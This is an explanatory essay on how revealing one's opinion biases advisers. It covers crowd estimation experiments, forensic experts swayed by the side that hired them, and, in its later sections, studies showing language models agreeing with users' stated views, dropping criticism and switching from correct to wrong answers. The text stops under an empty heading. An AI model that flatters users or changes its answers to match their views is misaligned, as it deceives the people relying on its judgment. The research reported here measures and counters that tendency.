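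### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | First estimates? | What people learned | Individual answers | Group answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | The average, or all estimates | Better, on Farrell's re-analysis | No significant change in the geometric mean |
| Becker and colleagues, decentralised | Yes | The average of four neighbours | Better | Mean and median both better |
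| Becker and colleagues, centralised | Yes | Mostly one person's estimate | Better or worse, depending on that person | Better or worse, depending on that person |
| Navajas and colleagues | Yes | Arguments and estimates | Better | Better when averaged over several groups |
| Frey and van de Rijt | No | Earlier answers | Better | Majority more often wrong |

Lorenz's results and those from Becker's decentralised networks are more similar than the papers' titles suggest. In both, the diversity of estimates fell steeply and individuals became more accurate, while the group's answer changed much less. Becker found a gain of about a tenth in groups of 40, which an experiment with groups of 12, like Lorenz's, could easily miss. The two teams also summarised the estimates differently, and when estimates are skewed, that choice alone can determine whether the same revisions count as an improvement.

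The other differences are more substantial. A centralised network moves the crowd's average close to one person's opinion, so it helps only when that person happens to pull the average towards the truth. A crowd that starts with a large shared error has more to gain from being moved than one that starts near the truth. But someone consulting a panel seldom knows how large its error was at the start, because she would need the true answer to find out.

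### The minister and a single adviser

None of these experiments tested a decision-maker with one adviser, though other experiments do, so applying them to the minister is an inference. If she gives her forecast and then asks the AI for its own, the AI is in the position of the second speaker in Frey and van de Rijt's sequence, because it answers after seeing her view and has not recorded a first estimate. If she sends the same message to five advisers, she also becomes the centre of a star network, and their combined answer will lean towards hers whether she is right or wrong. Her panel would be worse off than Becker's centralised networks in one respect, because everyone in those networks first answered alone.

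If she and the AI both record an estimate before exchanging them, they look more like a very small decentralised network. The exchange should then help if the less accurate of the two moves further towards the other's estimate. Less accurate people tended to revise more in Becker's experiment, but that is little evidence of how an AI would behave. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a reason not to assume that human results carry over.

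The difference between individual and group accuracy matters even with two judges. Suppose the minister expects a delay of 6 months, the AI's first estimate is 12, and the true figure will be 9. If she tells the AI her forecast and it moves halfway towards it, it answers 9, which is correct. But if she treats that 9 as an independent opinion and averages it with her own 6, she gets 7.5. If the AI had stayed at 12, averaging would have given her 9. Her conclusion is less accurate, even though the AI's answer improved, because she counted her own forecast twice.

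## Does the order matter between one adviser and one decision-maker?

The order matters because people who see someone else's estimate before making their own tend to move towards it further than they realise. The minister can sway the AI by stating her forecast first, and the AI can sway her if she reads its answer before settling on her own. Experiments with pairs of people have mostly studied the person who receives the advice, so they are most relevant to when the minister should write down her forecast. The evidence on what an adviser should know comes largely from courts and forensic laboratories, where experts often learn who is paying them, or whom the police suspect, before they examine anything.

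### Dating the Ming dynasty

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked students at the University of Waterloo to date 100 historical events, such as the start of the Ming dynasty and the completion of the Empire State Building. Some students saw another student's guess before making their own. Others guessed first and then saw the other student's guess. Everyone then stated the probability that the true year lay in a range around the other student's guess. The range was wider for older events. It was 1910 to 1930 for a guess of 1920, and 1460 to 1580 for a guess of 1520.

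Both groups had the same information when they stated this probability. If the students who saw the advice first had used it only as evidence, they should have trusted it no more than the others did. But if the advice had also shifted what they took to be their own opinion, someone else would seem to have independently reached a similar answer, and they should have trusted the advice more. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation.

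In the first experiment, 120 students were split into 40 sets of three, each with one adviser, one student who saw the adviser's guesses before making their own, and one who saw them afterwards. In the second, 151 students saw the guesses of a single adviser, whose accuracy had been the median in the first experiment. About half of those who saw the advice before guessing also rated how much it had influenced them, from 0 to 10. Their most common answer was 10, so they knew they were using it.

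Knowing that the adviser had influenced them didn't make students trust the advice less. Those who had just rated the adviser's influence trusted the advice about as much as those who hadn't, and these two groups combined trusted it more than the students who had guessed first. But a student can know that advice influenced her and still underestimate how much.

The third experiment separated deliberate use of the advice from influence that people don't notice. The advice was the same adviser's guesses as before, and each of 88 students gave two guesses for every event. The "own" guess was supposed to ignore the advice, and the "final" guess could take it into account. For their "own" guess, students who had already seen the advice had to say what they would have guessed without it.

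| Experiment and guess | Median distance from the adviser's guess: own guess first | Advice first | Average probability given to the adviser's range: own guess first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 10 years | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 51 years | 10 years | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| 3, "own" guess | 55 years | 20 years | 48.8% | 54.4% |
| 3, "final" guess | 21 years | 12 years | Same as above | Same as above |

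The drop from 55 years to 20 is what Koehler and Beauregard call contamination, the unnoticed influence of the advice. The further drop from 20 to 12 is deliberate use of it. The advice therefore affected students who saw it first twice. Their supposedly independent guesses were already as close to the adviser's as the final guesses of students who had knowingly taken the advice, and their own final guesses were closer still.

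In the third experiment, everybody could use the advice in the final guess, and the difference in trust remained. This weakens the explanation that, in the earlier experiments, students who could use the advice in their guesses took this as a sign that the experimenters endorsed it. The two groups also did not differ significantly in the weight they gave their own guesses and the adviser's when combining them, which weakens the explanation that people give more weight to whatever they see first.

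It is less certain that the students were unaware of the influence. They had to imagine a guess they had never made, and a student with no idea when the Ming dynasty began may have had little to go on except the date on the screen. Koehler and Beauregard found that the closeness of the "own" guesses to the adviser's statistically accounted for the whole difference in trust. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't vary that closeness independently.

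Guessing first also had only a modest effect on trust, lowering it by three to six percentage points. In the last two experiments, the adviser's ranges contained the true year for only 15 of the 100 events. Even students who guessed first gave those ranges about a 50% chance of containing it, so they still trusted the adviser far too much.

Its effect on the estimates was much larger. Suppose the minister would expect a delay of 6 months without advice, the AI says 12, and her estimates move in the same proportions as the median distances in the third experiment. If she writes down 6 before reading the AI's answer, she ends up at 9.7. If she reads the answer first, she will think her own opinion is 9.8, and she ends up at 10.7. The final figures are only a month apart, but in the second case she believes that she and the AI differed by about two months rather than six, so she doesn't see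 the full size of a disagreement that was worth investigating. People may respond differently to an AI's number than to a fellow student's.

### When people with no opinion do better

Koehler and Beauregard acknowledged that contamination could sometimes improve a judgment. Earlier research had found that people usually give their own opinions too much weight, so being pulled towards someone else's opinion might partly correct for that. Koehler and Beauregard did not report whether the students' date estimates became more accurate.

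Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, measured accuracy, and their results seem at first to count against making a first estimate. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group saw the name of each food, wrote down a guess, and then saw five guesses drawn at random from those of earlier participants. A "blindfold" group saw a letter instead of the food's name, along with six guesses by people who had known what the food was.

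The blindfolded students missed by an average of 66.0 calories, while those who knew the food missed by 76.2. The advice helped the students who knew the food, whose first guesses had missed by 91.2, but they left those guesses unchanged in 52.5% of cases. Although they had six opinions, counting their own, they did about as well as someone who averaged two opinions chosen at random. They were also more confident than the blindfolded students. On average, they put their chance of being within 15% of the truth at 56%, compared with 47% for the blindfolded students.

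The blindfold, however, hid the subject of the question, so the blindfolded students saw all the advice but had nothing to base a first estimate on. Blind consultation hides the other opinion but not the question. To blindfold the AI in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's sense, the minister would have to ask it how late "project D" will be and give it only six other people's forecasts.

Their second study, with 89 students, suggests that having an opinion is the problem, even when nobody asks for it. Nobody wrote down a first guess this time, and both groups saw six pieces of advice. The students who knew the food missed by 76.0 calories and those who didn't missed by 66.1, almost the same as before. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel infer that people form a private estimate as soon as they know the question, then favour advice close to it. If so, the minister gains nothing by leaving her forecast unwritten.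 It will still affect how she reads the AI's answer, and she will have no record of it.

First guesses were valuable when the people who made them didn't control the weighting. In the first study, a plain average of each student's first guess and the five pieces of advice missed by 55.2 calories, which was better than either group's final estimates. So the first guess was worth collecting and counting as one opinion among six, but the students mistakenly gave it much more weight than that.

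In the third study, 92 students saw five pieces of advice for each food. The blindfolded group first made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise. They revised about 80% of their estimates, and their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their accuracy didn't improve. Their average error went from 63.9 calories to 66.2, a difference small enough to be chance. That was still lower than the average error of 78.2 among students who had known the food throughout.

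Seeing advice before forming an opinion helped in this study, while Koehler and Beauregard treat it as contamination. The number of advisers probably explains much of the difference. In the calorie studies, a single random guess missed by about 91 calories and the average of five missed by about 59. Someone who moves towards the middle of five such guesses is therefore moving towards an estimate that is likely to be much better than her own. If she has only one guess to move towards, from a person no better informed than she is, she just replaces her own error with the other person's, unless she stops about halfway.

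The minister can lose as much accuracy by sticking to her own view as by consulting an AI that echoes it. In the original calculation, she is right 80% of the time if the AI never echoes her and she follows it whenever they disagree. If she instead sticks to her plan in half of the disagreements, regardless of their merits, she is right 70% of the time. That is the same result as if she followed the AI whenever they disagreed but it echoed her in half of all cases. Withholding her opinion therefore helps only if she is willing to change her plan when the AI disagrees.

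One remedy is to have someone else combine the opinions. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe a panel of physicians drafting guidelines for gallbladder surgery, whose administrator gave no opinion and combined the members' views with an averaging formula. They also accept that a decision-maker who knows more than her advisers should give her own view more weight. The students and advisers in their study knew equally little about calories, and sticking to one's own guess is hardest to justify in that case.

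### Experts who know who hired them

The cases so far involve people whose judgment shifted when they received a number. The minister also wants to know whether an adviser's judgment shifts just from knowing who is asking. Real court cases can't easily show this, for the same reason that the drug studies in Goldman's example couldn't. Lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, so the two sides' experts might differ before anyone hires them.

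Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from case files, supposedly for a large legal case. The experts all met the same lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all scored the same offenders on two standard instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which requires a good deal of judgment, and the Static-99R, which requires less.

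According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the meeting with the lawyer lasted 15 minutes. On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts then gave psychopathy scores about 3 points higher, on average, than the defence's on a 40-point scale. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

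The Static-99R scores differed less. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a forensic psychologist's account of the experiment, reports a statistically significant difference in only one of four cases. It also reports that in one case the prosecution's experts gave psychopathy scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's experts gave scores from about 17 to 34, so knowing an expert's side did little to predict that expert's score. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) summarises follow-up surveys, which suggested that experts knew about this kind of bias in general but often didn't see that they were vulnerable to it themselves.

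The experiment doesn't show what about the lawyer swayed the experts. He told them which side they were on, made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more paid work. One remark was arguably evidence. As the prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. An expert who believed this had some reason to expect a dangerous offender. But the psychopathy checklist includes items such as whether a man comes across as glib in his file, and that doesn't depend on what prosecutors generally do. And a court that already knows how prosecutors choose their cases would count that fact twice if the expert built it into the score.

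An AI system isn't hoping for another contract, so the hint of future work has no obvious counterpart when the minister consults one. The other two influences do have counterparts, which are the sender's identity and any remark about how well the project is going.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them they were working for the defence, the accessory prosecution or the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the accessory prosecution. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a small effect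 on the ratings. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier work in which Arbiyah and colleagues tried and failed to create such a bias with letters from the two sides.

When the bias appears, asking experts to be even-handed seems a weak remedy. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, students acting as expert witnesses were told to consider arguments for and against the hypothesis, and in a further experiment they also received three alternative scenarios. Neither removed the effect. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants compare rival hypotheses systematically in a matrix, and this made no significant difference to how they selected evidence. These results make it hard to rely on an instruction such as "be objective", though they don't prove that not telling experts which side they are working for would work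 better.

### Hiding the client from the expert

Murrie's experts knew which side they were working for before they opened a file. In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposed that American litigants use experts who don't know this. The litigant asks an intermediary to select a qualified expert. Robertson and Yokum, in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, add that the intermediary also pays the expert, so the payment doesn't reveal who the litigant is. According to Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, the expert learns which party requested the opinion only after reviewing the case and forming that opinion.

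The expert therefore sees the facts of the case and knows there is a dispute, but cannot tell which answer would please the client. The equivalent for the minister would be to have someone outside her office ask the AI, without saying whether the question came from the ministry, the contractor or a newspaper.

Courts can already appoint neutral experts, but Robertson argues that proposals to rely on them have had little success in the American system, where each side expects to present its own case. His scheme doesn't require either side to be public-spirited. The law protects much of a lawyer's preparatory work from disclosure, so he considers asking for a blind opinion a cheap strategy with no risk. If the opinion is favourable, the litigant can present an expert whom the other side can't easily dismiss as a hired gun.

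This incentive is also a weakness. If a litigant can keep unfavourable opinions private, she can ask several blinded experts and present only one who agrees with her. Suppose each expert, working independently, has a 20% chance of supporting a weak case. If she asks five, there is a 67% chance that at least one will support it. Every opinion is honest, but the court hears only the one she chose. Blinding experts therefore needs to be combined with a record of how many the client asked. The same would be true for a minister who could put her question to an AI as often as she liked.

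The evidence for the proposal is more about persuasion than accuracy. Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial to test whether blinded experts are more persuasive than ordinary ones. The Civil Jury Project promises litigants quicker settlements and better outcomes at trial. Jurors may be right to trust a blinded expert more, but their trust doesn't show that the expert's opinion is more often correct.

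Hiding the client also cannot remove the opinions an expert already holds. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists working where the death penalty was in force. Eighteen would take capital cases only for the defence, and they were the group most opposed to the death penalty. None would work only for the prosecution. Another 42 refused all capital cases, and they were more opposed to the death penalty, on average, than the 140 who would work for either side. An intermediary choosing at random from those willing to take any case would therefore draw on a pool that was less opposed to the death penalty, on average, than the experts it excluded.

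### Releasing the context in stages

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they know whom the police suspect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing that examiners' expectations had influenced their conclusions. It also describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had earlier judged to match. When told that someone had matched the prints in error, they were likely to change their verdict to "no match" or "cannot decide".

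It is often impossible to hide all the context, because the examiner needs some of it. An examiner comparing a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print, for example, has to see the suspect's print. Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that Itiel Dror and colleagues developed, therefore controls the order in which the examiner sees the material. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the examiner first studies the print from the scene alone and records its distinctive features. Whoever supplies the material holds back the suspect's print until that record exists. The examiner then compares the two prints and may still change the original analysis, but only within limits, and must document each change.

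The procedure guards against circular reasoning. An examiner who already has the suspect's print can look for its features in a smudge and count a resemblance as a match. *Biased and Biasing* notes that this kind of circular reasoning played a role in the FBI's mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield, and that the FBI laboratory afterwards emphasized a linear approach more.

An expanded version applies the same idea to other kinds of expert work. Experts still receive only information relevant to their task, in an order that depends on its objectivity, relevance and potential to bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a forensic pathologist, who should examine the body before anything else.

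Context can be good evidence. A pathologist who knows that the police found the body in a garage with a car engine running has a sound reason to test for carbon monoxide, and could reach a worse conclusion without that information. Staged release largely avoids this problem because the pathologist still gets the information, only later. Unlike full disclosure at the start, it also produces a record of what the pathologist concluded from the body alone and what changed after the police report arrived. The context probably helped if it led to a new test, but probably didn't if the same marks on the skin went from "unclear" to "consistent with the police account".

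Staging also has a drawback. The students in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's study gave too little weight to what they learned after forming an opinion, and an examiner who has signed a first analysis may do the same. This is another reason to begin with the most objective material, so that if experts cling to their first view, it at least rests on the best evidence.

Some tasks also require context from the start. *Decision-making at the crime scene* describes Dror and Kukucka's proposal that investigators form an impression of a scene before hearing anything about it, but objects that it is unclear how this would work in practice. An investigator who doesn't know that neighbours heard a shot may not search for a cartridge case, and by the time she finds out, other people may have walked through the room.

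The minister's question is easier to present in stages, because the documents won't change in the meantime. She can send the construction record first, then the contractor's letter about the signalling, and her own forecast last, and have the AI record an estimate after each. If she reveals her opinion too early, she can start again in a new conversation, provided the system keeps no memory of the old one.

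## Does hiding the principal's view change what an AI says?

Hiding the principal's view changes an AI's answers. Language models agree with users more, and criticise them less, when their input reveals the user's view. On factual questions, hiding the user's opinion makes the models' answers more accurate if the opinion is wrong and less accurate if it is right. A view is also hard to hide completely, because the wording of a question, the attached documents and the system's memory of the user can all indicate it.

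### Telling and asking

*Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. An AI turned each question into ten assertions, five making the claim and five denying it. Each set of five had a flat statement, a belief and a conviction in the first person ("I believe that…", "I am convinced that…"), and the same belief and conviction attributed to "the user". With the original questions, this gave 440 matched prompts, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one ten times.

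Two AI graders scored every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. That figure is a difference in score, not the share of replies that were sycophantic. The difference is surprisingly large, since 24% of 15 is 3.6 points and the median score across conditions was only 1.

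Sycophancy rose with the certainty of the assertion. Most of the increase was between flat statements and beliefs, with little further increase for convictions. Sycophancy was also higher with "I believe" than with "the user believes".

Part of the gap between questions and assertions probably comes from the scoring. The graders were looking for excessive agreement, and a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Every assertion takes a side, so the differences among assertions are better evidence that models respond to how committed the user seems.

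### Rewriting the assertion

Dubois and colleagues then tested a two-step remedy. One model rewrote the user's assertion as a question, and a second model received only the question and answered it. In a one-step version, a single model did both jobs, so its input still included the original assertion. For comparison, they told models to respond "without being sycophantic".

All three approaches helped, and the two-step version helped most. According to the study's statistical model, it cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given level by a factor of about 5.4, compared with 2.6 for the one-step version and 1.9 for the instruction. Only the two-step version hid the assertion from the model that answered, so hiding a view seems to help more than just rewording it, although the one-step and two-step versions also used different prompts.

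The minister could easily copy this remedy by having someone on her staff, or another AI, turn "I'm confident the line will open by 1 December" into "Will the line open by 1 December?" The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary for general readers recommends that users do this themselves, by asking whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it.

The experiment can't show that she would get a more accurate answer, because its questions had no correct answers. Dubois and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether replies stay factual after the rewriting. The graders were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the three models tested, and Sonnet gave considerably higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5. Each conversation was a single message written by an AI.

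### When the hidden opinion is right

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how a user's opinion affects models' accuracy. They gave about 42,000 trivia and science questions to 14 open-weight models. Each model saw every question with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. All 14 were most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one.

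Wrong opinions lowered accuracy most when the user presented them as shared, by writing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The models then averaged 28% accuracy, compared with 57% when they saw the question alone. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. Larger models switched away from correct answers less often than smaller ones, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes.

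Whether hiding her view makes the AI more accurate therefore depends on how often the minister is right. Let *p* be that frequency, *g* the accuracy the AI gains from hearing a correct view, and *d* the accuracy it loses from hearing a wrong one. Telling the AI her view raises its average accuracy if

p × g > (1 − p) × d

If a correct view improves the AI's accuracy as much as a wrong one reduces it, telling the AI her view helps whenever she is right more than half the time, as she is in the running example at 60%. If a wrong view hurts twice as much as a correct one helps, she has to be right more than two-thirds of the time, so at 60% telling the AI her view would make it less accurate.

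A minister who tells the AI her view risks counting her own opinion twice, even when the information helps the AI. She does better to get its first estimate before sharing her view.

### A stranger's conduct and the user's own

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven models judged the same behaviour in a stranger and in the user. The study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on "the narrator's actions" in response to five differently worded requests, and the study treated the majority verdict as that model's independent evaluation. The model then received the same post as a message from the user, with no request attached.

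Models often dropped their criticism when replying to the person who deserved it. Llama did this most often and Claude least often.

| Model | Posts where it independently judged the narrator wrong | Share of those verdicts dropped when replying to the narrator | Share of favourable verdicts that turned critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% |
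| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 27.7% | 0% |

The figures in the last column are based on very few posts. Llama independently sided with the narrator in only 25 cases, so its 4.0% represents a single post. The drop in criticism is much better supported, since it is based on more than 140 posts for each of these models.

On 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, models tended to soften their disagreement without reversing it. Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8% of cases, and from partial to full agreement in 39.5%. The figures were 17.6% and 14.4% for Claude, and 13.2% and 9.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 stopped taking a position in 17.6% of the cases where it had disagreed and 23.5% of those where it had partly agreed.

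The comparison has a weakness, because only the independent prompt included a request for an evaluation, and some models may have left out their criticism because nobody had asked for it. There is also no way to tell which verdict was better, and a model that condemns 94% of narrators may be too harsh.

The independent condition also hid less than a blind consultation would. It kept the narrator's side of the story and concealed only that the narrator was the user. If the minister presents her plan as a colleague's, she may get franker criticism of it, but her prompt will still show the AI what the plan's author thinks.

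### Where the opinion enters

If the minister has already revealed her view, she might ask the AI to ignore it. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. The paper examines the inner workings of three small open models, using questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong once the user stated a wrong one.

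A language model processes text through a stack of layers, building up an internal state that it uses to produce the next word. Chen and colleagues ran a model with the opinion in the prompt, but replaced its state at one layer with the state from a run without the opinion. If the model then returned to the right answer, the original state at that layer must have carried the opinion's influence.

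In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the replacement started to restore the right answer at around layer 12. To find out when the model retrieves an answer, the researchers used prompts that contained no opinion and swapped the letters of two options. With these prompts, replacing the state made almost no difference before layer 17. So several layers before the model retrieved an answer, the opinion had already reached the place where the answer would form.

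This suggests that the model doesn't first reach a blind answer and then change it to agree with the user. If so, it may have no unaffected first estimate to report when the minister tells it to disregard what she said, much as people who have seen advice struggle to say what they would have guessed without it.

Chen and colleagues traced the opinion's influence to a set of attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. In Llama, switching off a few of them removed most sycophantic answers and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as the lightest and most abundant element instead of hydrogen. So deleting the date won't hide the minister's forecast if the rest of her message still implies it.

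When asked only "Are you sure?", the models relied on a largely different set of attention heads, some of which seemed to suppress the original answer. These results come only from questions where the opinion had changed the answer, and from models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may work differently.

### The newest models

Most of the models in these experiments have newer successors. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including several released in September 2026, on 20 personal decisions such as what to name a cat, and allowed them to reply only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's own preference for one would cancel out.

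When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", models answered yes 24 percentage points more often, on average, than when the user only asked whether Luna was the better choice. The increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models. This is the closest of Parikh's comparisons to a test of judgments made with the user's view shown against judgments made with it hidden, and it shows that recent models still respond to a stated preference.

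Parikh also tested tag questions, which reveal a preference in a single word. The table shows how often some of the newest models said yes. The last two columns are sums of rounded differences, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | "Is Luna the better choice?" | "Luna is the better choice, right?" | "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 30% | 65% |
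| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 20% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 2% | 18% |
| Average of all 106 | 48% | 41% | 68% |

Older models tended to agree a little more when the user added "right?", but many newer ones agreed less. These newer models seem to be reacting to the form of the sentence rather than being more sceptical in general. They still agreed more with a user who had "settled on" a choice, and ending with "correct?" had much the same effect as "right?". Parikh suggests that developers may have trained them against requests of this kind, though the data can't confirm it.

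An AI that disagrees with the minister because she sounds too sure of herself is still influenced by her, so its disagreement is less informative than it should be. Hiding her view prevents both this overcorrection and flattery.

She can't solve the problem by sounding tentative either. Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more when the user said "maybe" than when the user said "right?". Some of this is reasonable, since a model can agree that Luna might be the better choice and also that the other name might be. But the gap was still about 21 points when the user asked "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where that explanation is less convincing. Dubois and colleagues found that certainty increased sycophancy, so neither tone is reliably safe.

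### Leaks without a stated opinion

Wording can push an answer in many other ways. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave six models questions about moral conflicts, the quality of written answers and public debates, and appended hints for or against a position. They compared opposite hints with each other, not with a neutral prompt, so their results show how far wording can move a model's answer but not what the model would have answered without a hint. Firmer hints generally moved the models further, and hints phrased as commands had the strongest and most consistent effect. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect in some and increased it in others.

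The choice of documents can reveal a view even if the question is neutral. None of these experiments tested selective evidence, but a simple example shows the danger. Suppose the ministry has eight independent reports on the rail line, four pointing to an on-time opening and four to a delay, and each should double the odds of the outcome it favours. An AI that starts from even odds and reads all eight should stay at 50%. If the minister's staff attach all four reports that favour an on-time opening but only one that favours a delay, the odds become 8 to 1, and the AI should put the chance of an on-time opening at 89%. Its answer reflects the staff's optimism, even though it reasoned correctly from what it received and never heard the minister's opinion. Only someone who knows what else was in the file could spot the problem.

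Stored memory is harder to notice, because the user may not see what the system has added to her message. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with messages written to suit invented users, and counted how often a model endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised that rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect depended largely on the profile matching the message.

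A long past conversation with a user, even a different user, also raised the rate by about 2 points, while a long exchange about maths, science and coding lowered it slightly. In all of these conditions the user also stated the claim, so the experiment shows that memory can make a model more deferential to a view the user has stated, but not that memory reveals a view the user has hidden. Still, a system with a memory of drafting the minister's speech about the new line could probably infer her forecast even if she left it out of her question.

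Memory can also affect an answer without containing any opinion. Li, Menon and colleagues gave models a background note saying that the user had recently been feeling a particular emotion, then showed them the Reddit posts again. The note had no bearing on whether the user had behaved badly, but models dropped their criticism more often with it than without it, by an average of 12.9 percentage points for lonely users and 7.8 for joyful ones.

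There is less evidence about the asker's identity. Seo and colleagues had users give an opinion while claiming to be experts or admitting that they weren't. Average accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between the two. This suggests that a user's claimed status adds little weight to their stated opinion on a factual question, but it doesn't show how a model responds when it knows only who is asking. Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment with forensic experts came closer to testing the effect of identity alone. An equivalent test for AI would send a model the same neutral question from the ministry, the contractor and a newspaper.

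### Habits that need no cue

Hiding the minister's view removes something for the AI to agree with, but it doesn't remove a general tendency to agree. Some models showed this tendency on Parikh's neutral questions, in which the user named two options and asked whether one was better. Each option was asked about in turn, so a consistent judge could say yes to at most half of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 said yes to 79% and Muse Spark 1.3 to 69%, so both must often have called each option better than the other. Most models leaned toward no, and the average rate of yes answers was 31%.

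If an AI would say yes both to "Will the line open on time?" and to "Will the line open late?", the minister learns nothing from its yes to the first question, even if she has hidden her view. In Goldman's terms, the AI is a non-discriminating reflector of the question.

Post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to respond to users, seems to produce at least some of the tendency to please. Parikh examined four open models before and after this stage. Before it, none clearly agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Afterwards, all four did, by 10 to 28 percentage points, and all four were also more likely than before to agree with a stated preference.

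One common explanation is that people reward flattery when they rate a model's replies, and developers then train the model on those ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for this in three collections of ratings. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the user often deserved the agreement.

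Automated graders may add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained with instructions that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

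A model with such habits may reassure anyone who asks whether a railway will open on time, because most people want to hear that it will. The minister can prevent an automatic yes by asking for the opening month or a probability. That won't remove a bias towards good news, which she could detect only by comparing the AI's past forecasts with what happened.

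## Do several runs or several models make an independent panel?

Several runs of one model don't make an independent panel, and several models provide far fewer independent estimates than there are models. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the errors it makes every time. Different models often make the same mistakes, even when competing companies built them. Researchers have also had AI systems play panels of experts who answer, read a summary and revise, but the two designs described below did not test whether revising made the answers more accurate.

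### One model, many times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the minister can ask it the same question in two new conversations and get different answers. Suppose she asks 100 times how late the rail line will be. The answers scatter around 6 months, typically by about 3, and the line eventually opens 11 months late. The average of her 100 answers will usually fall within about 0.3 months of 6, which looks precise but is still about five months too low.

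With a yes-or-no question, taking the majority answer from several runs makes the model's more likely answer even more likely. If each run has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 runs is right 75% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance, the majority is right 25% of the time, so the minister would have done better to ask once.

A model can also be consistently wrong, and other models can make the same error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models tested got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each had usually chosen it in most of its runs. The comparison is exploratory and involves few shared errors, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

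### Different models, shared mistakes

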